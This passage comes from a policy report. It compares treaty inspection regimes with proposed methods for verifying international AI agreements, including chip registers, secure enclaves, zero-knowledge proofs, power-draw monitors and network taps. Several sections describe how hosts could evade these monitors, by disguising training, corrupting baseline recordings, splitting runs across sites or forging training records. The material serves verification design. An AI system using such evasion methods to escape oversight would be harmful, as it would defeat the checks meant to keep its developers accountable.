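5. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.
6. The team has up to 84 hours on the site unless the host agrees to more. Its report describes what it found and how far the host cooperated.

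Suppose a factory has 40 rooms and the inspectors may choose any 8 of them at random. If the host hides forbidden work in one room, they have a 20% chance of picking it. A weapons programme probably needs more space than that. If it occupies five rooms, the chance that the inspectors miss all of them is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.31,

so they have a 69% chance of entering at least one. An honest host has shown them only a fifth of its rooms. The method works less well if a violation fits in a cupboard, or if the host can move it while the two sides argue about the boundary.

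Restricted testing also protects secrets, because an instrument that reports only whether a nerve agent is present doesn't reveal the recipe for a new paint. Inspectors still have to trust the instrument, and the host has to trust that it reports nothing else.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requested

By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. OPCW records none in 2024 either. It still trains for one and reports to its members on its readiness, for example in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

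The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention but never asked for an inspection. After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed suspected chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for inspectors instead. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible.

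Governments have several reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. A request may reveal what their spies know. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government has cleaned the site, that government can claim that the inspection cleared it. It may also retaliate with a request of its own. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, which contradicts the treaty and gives other countries an excuse to do the same.

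The threat of a challenge inspection becomes less credible each time a government makes a serious accusation without requesting one. Some supporters of the convention think the threat deters cheating even if no government ever requests an inspection, and that may have been true in the early years.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, then built a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol to add checks, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, and to accept visits to randomly selected declared sites. It would also have allowed a member to request an investigation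 of a suspected violation.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes couldn't save it. Negotiations stopped soon afterwards. The American objections fell into three groups:

- **Detection.** The same fermenters and freeze-dryers can make vaccines or weapons. A weapons laboratory can be small, and its staff can clean it before a visit, so inspectors would rarely catch a cheat.
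- **Defence secrets.** Inspectors in a biodefence laboratory might learn which diseases the country couldn't protect its soldiers against.
- **Commercial secrets.** A sample of a company's production strain, or a look at its process, could be worth a great deal to a competitor. American drug companies opposed random visits. In 1994, Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites under a separate arrangement with Moscow, and the company's unhappy account of the experience hardened the industry's position.

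Supporters replied that inspectors could be useful without proving innocence. Inspections would make cheating harder because a government would have to invent an innocent purpose for each suspicious building and keep its story consistent for years. They thought managed access could protect both kinds of secret, since the draft let the host decide how much visitors saw during a random visit. Chemical inspectors were already visiting some pharmaceutical plants without known disasters. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists argued that the United States had helped weaken the draft and then complained that it was weak.

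The reply about secrets is fairly convincing, but letting the host decide what visitors see makes detection harder, because they are unlikely to find anything it wants to hide. More intrusive visits would have exposed more secrets and might still have missed a small laboratory. The United States was asked to accept some risk to its secrets in return for little assurance about anyone else, and it would have faced almost no penalty for refusing. But its position also protected activities that others might have questioned. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a test model of a germ bomb. Officials said the projects were defensive.

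In CBW Magazine (2024), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that any future attempt to strengthen the convention will need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons. They don't expect an opportunity soon.

### Audits of aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards but leaves each state to enforce them. Since 1999 it has audited how well states enforce them. Auditors first send the national regulator a long questionnaire. They then visit its offices, interview staff and check samples of its files to see, for example, whether it had good reason to license an airline. ICAO publishes the results, and the state must produce a plan to correct any failings.

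ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments can use its findings to restrict flights. In 2015, auditors reported that Thailand's regulator had licensed airlines without checking them properly, and ICAO published a warning about the country. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States, after its own assessment, barred Thai carriers from starting new American routes. After Thailand reorganised its regulator and rechecked its airlines, ICAO removed the warning in 2017.

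States accept audits of their aviation regulators partly because a country whose regulator nobody trusts may face a separate investigation by every country its airlines fly to. The auditors also see few valuable secrets, since they examine a regulator's licences and procedures rather than new engine designs. Airlines mostly benefit from the audits, because passengers tend to doubt the safety of other airlines after one has a crash.

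### Evaluations of financial controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, uses similar pressure against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no founding treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards through the FATF or its regional partners. Officials from other members evaluate each country in turn. They read its laws, spend about two weeks there interviewing officials and banks, and assess whether the laws work in practice. The members then discuss the draft and publish the report.

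The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" and monitor its progress. Foreign banks then check payments by customers in that country more carefully or stop doing business with them. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For a country with an economy of $50 billion, that is $3.8 billion. Most finance ministers would rather let evaluators in than risk a loss of that size.

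This pressure is less effective against large economies. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on making companies' real owners known to the authorities, but never put it on the grey list. Foreign banks can do without customers in a small country much more easily than without dollars. Governments can also pass laws that look good in an evaluation and then enforce them badly, so the FATF added ratings for effectiveness in 2013.

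### The cases compared

| Case | Reciprocity | Price of refusal | Telling permitted from forbidden | Secrets exposed | Industry support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Low; armed states get lighter terms | High: lost supplies, possible sanctions | Fairly easy at declared sites, hard at hidden ones | Plant designs and processes | Wary, then satisfied by limits |
| Chemical inspections | High | Moderate: restricted trade | Fairly easy with samples and lists | Processes and products | Strong |
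| Biological protocol (failed) | High on paper | Low | Very hard | Drug development and biodefence | American drug companies opposed random visits |
| Aviation audits | High | High: lost routes | Fairly easy against detailed standards | Few | Mostly strong |
| Financial evaluations | High on paper, uneven in practice | High for small economies | Moderate | Few | Mixed |

Five cases are too few to say how much each condition matters, and the conditions overlap. For instance, industry is more likely to support inspections when inspectors see few secrets. But states could refuse the biological protocol with few consequences, which is not true of any of the four systems that survived. Full reciprocity seems less essential, because most countries accepted the unequal nuclear bargain.

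### How far the comparison holds for AI

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis rejected the nuclear model for AI because AI has no equivalent of uranium. Mauricio Baker gave a qualified defence of the comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with suitable preparations, verifying AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed. The two positions are partly compatible, since inspectors can count chips, as Baker says, but chips have far more lawful uses than highly enriched uranium.

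A bigger difference is which countries would have to accept the inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts its heaviest demands on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would do most of its work in the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and face lighter demands under that treaty. The missile treaties are a better precedent for those two countries, but they covered a few military sites, whereas AI inspections would cover private companies with customers all over the world.

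*Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from chemical and biological agreements as well as nuclear ones. Chemical inspection resembles what AI would need, because it covers private firms, protects trade secrets and begins with declarations. However, chemical companies could support a ban on products they had no wish to sell. AI developers make money from general ability, which may also be what worries inspectors. Limits on it would threaten their main business, so their support will probably be harder to win. Covering equipment to protect trade secrets also works only when inspectors can test separately for what is banned. In an AI laboratory, the log that inspectors would need to read to check whether a model misbehaved may also contain a customer's secrets.

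Biology is the least encouraging precedent. Under Vaynman and Volpe's theory, it is probably close to AI, because outsiders can't easily tell peaceful uses from military ones in either field. AI is easier to monitor for now, because training the most advanced models takes large data centres that draw a great deal of power, while a biological weapons laboratory could fit in an ordinary building. If developers learn to produce equally dangerous models with much less computing power, AI will become harder to monitor, as biology already is.

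Based on aviation and finance, an easier first step would be to audit how governments oversee their own developers, as Trager and his colleagues propose. But Thailand needed access to foreign airports more than other countries needed Thai airlines. To put the same pressure on the United States or China, the countries that buy their AI would have to be willing to do without it, at least for a while.

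## Ways to check compliance while revealing less

Inspectors of chemical plants can protect a company's recipes by using an instrument that shows only whether a banned substance is present. Researchers are trying to build similar tools for AI, which would let an inspector check whether a developer or a state had followed a rule without seeing the model, the data or the code. As in the earlier example of two countries, inspections that reveal less can make a deal possible when it would otherwise fail.

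### Shavit's plan for training runs

Much of this research starts from a plan that Shavit (2023) set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from DeepMind. The plan relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but changing one character of the file changes the hash. The plan would work like this:

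1. At random moments, each AI chip copies the part of the model in its memory to storage and records a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. It gives inspectors only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers against an international register, read the recorded hashes and look for tampering.
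4. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the run it came from. It does so inside a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. A program there re-runs short stretches of the training to see whether the transcript is genuine, checks it against the agreed rules, and reports the result.

A chip used in a forbidden run would hold a hash that could not match the transcript of any permitted run, and inspectors would need to find only one such chip. Large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations within 30 days of its end. For a run 50 times larger, they would need to check only 60 a year.

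Shavit also estimated that a worldwide system for checking training runs of about 10²⁵ operations would need about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes there are ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100.

The plan left several problems unsolved. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and some may be impossible to find. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and a monitor has to distinguish that work from training. A register of chips wouldn't show where copies of a forbidden model went.

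### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extended the problem from training to all large-scale use of AI chips. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into four claims:

- The host, meaning the company or state under inspection, has described its declared work truthfully.
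- That work complies with the rules.
- The declared data centres aren't doing anything else.
- There are no hidden data centres.

Inspectors have to check all four, because a cheat will look for the one they check least well. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover every claim. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying.

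The verification layers that rely on people are closest to ready. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254, so a government that broke an agreement might have to trust hundreds of people to keep quiet. That protection will weaken if AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably. That research has received little funding. The grants they list for devices attached to AI hardware totaled $4.1 million in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for related work in 2025.

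### Sealed rooms

The simplest technical protection is a clean room, which Brundage and colleagues define as an isolated environment, physical or digital, where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of a leak. It may have a "clean team", whose members see confidential material but take no part in competitive decisions.

Reviewers in such a room can follow up anything odd, which makes this the most flexible method. The material stays hidden from everyone outside, but the reviewers will remember some of it. They also can't be sure that the model in the room is the one the company uses. Companies already allow simple versions of this. OpenAI, for example, let METR and Redwood Research use company devices to review its monitoring.

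Rival states would need something stricter. Baker and colleagues describe a computing cluster guarded by both sides. The inspectors supply and guard the computers in an inner room, while the host controls the space around it, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information comes out. If only "pass" or "fail" may leave, the host risks very little, but the inspectors can't explain a failure to anyone. AI auditors might eventually do the investigating, since the two sides could wipe an AI's memory afterwards. The paper lists these clusters among the things that still need to be built.

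### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data while working on it, so even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Two parties can agree on a program, confirm that the enclave is running it, and each send in material that the other never sees. On newer Nvidia systems, the encryption also covers the links between AI chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

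AVERI's sealed test of Google's Gemini used this method. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100. The questions covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. An earlier pilot, in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, used the obsolete GPT-2 and five rows of data.

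The computing overhead was small, under 5% according to a figure that Trask and colleagues take from Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some was proprietary, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which made the software, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the method for more than a benchmark.

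A government is unlikely to accept the same terms from a rival. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chip maker's enclaves, explains that users still have to trust whoever physically holds the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated practical attacks that need physical access, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist them better. In an international inspection, however, the guards would probably work for the country under inspection. The two sides could put the enclave in a jointly guarded room, but they would also have to build that room.

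### Signed records

Chips could also keep signed records of their ordinary work. Baker and colleagues describe certificates showing that a model came from particular code and data, or that an answer came from a particular model. The certificates can contain hashes instead of the material itself. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

A certificate shows which code ran, but not whether the code did what its owner claimed. The owner might also withhold an unfavorable certificate, so the chip would have to record all its work. That requires very secure hardware, but Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for enclaves and related security features. Some hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

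*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rates attestation as a supporting tool within one country but a major one between countries. That seems right, because a domestic regulator can search an office or prosecute someone for lying, while a foreign government often has little evidence besides the attested record.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove how its secret model scored on an auditor's test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like a hash. The auditor chooses the test afterward, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then runs the test and produces a proof of the score.

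Creating the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took under half a second. These times cover only the main operations on a short text, and leading models are much larger. Still, the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's chips, which is an important advantage between rivals.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step on an older kind of image network. At that speed, proving a run of a million steps would take more than 28 years. Fine-tuning is easier to prove if it changes only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17–31 seconds per step, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four days.

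The statement also has to be precise enough to write as a calculation, like "this model scored 12% on these questions" rather than "this model is safe to release." A proof about one model gives no information about a second model that the developer hasn't mentioned.

### Re-running samples of a training run

Inspectors could repeat a few segments of a training run instead of requiring proof of every step, as in Shavit's plan. If a developer saved its model at 10,000 evenly spaced points during training, re-running 50 of the intervals between them would take 0.5% of the original computation. The data could stay inside a trusted cluster.

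Honest repetitions don't match exactly, because small hardware differences build up. Inspectors have to allow some difference, but a generous allowance makes it easier to pass off a false record. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which deals with AI systems whose outputs vary, warns that a single re-run isn't enough to tell a lie from ordinary variation. Its method repeats the work several times and uses the median. Researchers have also produced false training records that passed early versions of these tests. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data before training starts, and that inspectors keep some of their tests secret.

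The overhead measurements come from tiny models. *SciCheck* (2026) tested a scheme on networks with 300,000 parameters. The spot checks took about a second, but the whole procedure took 1.7–2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, because the checker first did a complete training run for comparison. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can be checked reliably with so little overhead.

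### Power and network traffic

The methods so far mostly test what a host has declared, but sensors can help find undeclared work. Training and ordinary use of AI models make a chip draw power in different patterns, which an outsider can measure without reading any data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a detector distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on one Nvidia H200. When the operator disguised training, a strengthened detector still caught at least 99% of it for three of the four disguises.

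*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a similarly unintrusive way to check a chip's location. A trusted server times the chip's reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a chip drew during permitted work, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with 145,000 chips would produce about 16,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. They would also need to supervise the first recording closely,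 because Kimpson found that a corrupted recording could make the monitor miss training without any warning.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network tap on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The host could monitor the line to the inspectors to confirm that nothing else went through. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and have the host supply the original data to a secure facility for checking.

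The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It wouldn't directly stop secret work inside the building, but it should make it hard to send the results out over the tapped lines. Somebody would still have to watch for other ways of getting the results out.

The methods differ in what inspectors and hosts have to trust:

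| Method | What inspectors learn | What the two sides must trust | Furthest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | Whatever reviewers can establish there | Reviewers' discretion; the host's choice of material | Company reviews |
| Secure enclave | Result of an agreed test | Chip makers and whoever holds the machine | Pilots on a small commercial model |
| Signed records | Which code and data produced a result | The chips, and that no record is missing | Limited software |
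| Zero-knowledge proof | One exact fact about a model | The mathematics and the code | Prototypes up to 13 billion parameters |
| Re-running samples | Whether a training record is believable | Jointly guarded computers | Tests on tiny models |
| Power sensors | Whether chips do undeclared work | The sensors and the first recording | Tests on single chips |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches declared work | The taps and the guards around the site | Design |

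### How hard a large run is to hide

Suppose a state secretly carries out a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 14.5 million chip-days.

The state needs about 145,000 chips to finish in 100 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs around 200 megawatts. It also needs builders, a grid connection and a chip supplier, any of which might reveal the project. Finishing in a year instead would take about 40,000 chips, which is still a large project.

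Secret sites are easier to prevent if inspectors can track chips from the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so an international body could watch them all and record every sale. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for border guards to detect. A state that bought many chips before recording began would also have an untracked supply.

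If better training methods cut the necessary computing power to a tenth, the same run would need only 14,500 chips for 100 days. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

A developer might also spread its work over many sites. If the original run were divided among 100 data centres, each would use 1,450 chips and no site would stand out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. Investigators can detect this if they can classify the work at each site, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tries to do, and combine information from all the providers. If the providers are in different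 countries, their governments must agree to share that information.

### Sampling the declared records

Inspectors don't need to check every record of declared work. If 2% of the records are false and inspectors pick 100 at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

In the earlier example of two countries, cheating was no longer worthwhile once inspectors had a one-in-five chance of catching it. Checking twelve records would be enough to give them that chance, but they would need larger samples to catch rarer lies. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, inspectors who check 3,200 records have a 96% chance of finding a false record.

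These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If their test catches only half of the false records, 100 checks succeed 63% of the time. The way inspectors choose records also matters. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, declares 10,000 jobs and lies about one, which used a tenth of Larkfield's computing power. A simple random sample of 100 jobs has a 1% chance of including it. If inspectors instead pick 100 chip-hours at random and check the jobs they belong to, they will almost certainly find it.

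No sample of declared records will include work on chips that Larkfield never declared. To find that work, inspectors need the chip register, satellites and informants.

### Whether better tools would change a refusal

Better verification tools can reduce some concerns about secrecy. A developer that fears theft of its weights could let auditors test the model in a secure enclave. A government that doesn't want foreigners reading its training data could have a trusted cluster check the data and report only whether the data met the rule. Good tools may also reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat, because they detect more violations without exposing more secrets.

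These methods help less when the result itself is the secret, as it may have been in the dispute over Britain's testers. If a British test in an enclave showed that a model could break into a widely used American program, the enclave would protect the model's weights and the test questions, but the British would still learn about the program's weakness.

These methods don't resolve objections about authority, because someone still has to choose the test, set the pass mark, order a second look and decide what happens after a failure. The UN's scientific panel sees no confidential information, so no enclave or proof would have won it American support. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical ways to enforce AI agreements, does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. That scope is reasonable for a technical paper, but a method the survey describes as feasible may still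 be one that no government would allow.

Some tools could make these objections stronger. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would refuse to run forbidden work, or would slow down without regular approval. Such chips could prevent violations as well as detect them. But a state that installed them would be giving someone else the power to shut down its data centres, and it might fear losing them in a crisis. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce the danger, though a government that objects to outside control would probably still object.

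A government that refuses inspection can cite secrecy even if that isn't its main reason. That excuse would be harder to use if inspectors offered to use tools that reveal almost nothing secret, and the government's own experts had tested those tools and found them sound. If it still refused, other governments could reasonably conclude that it objected to the inspectors or to being checked at all.
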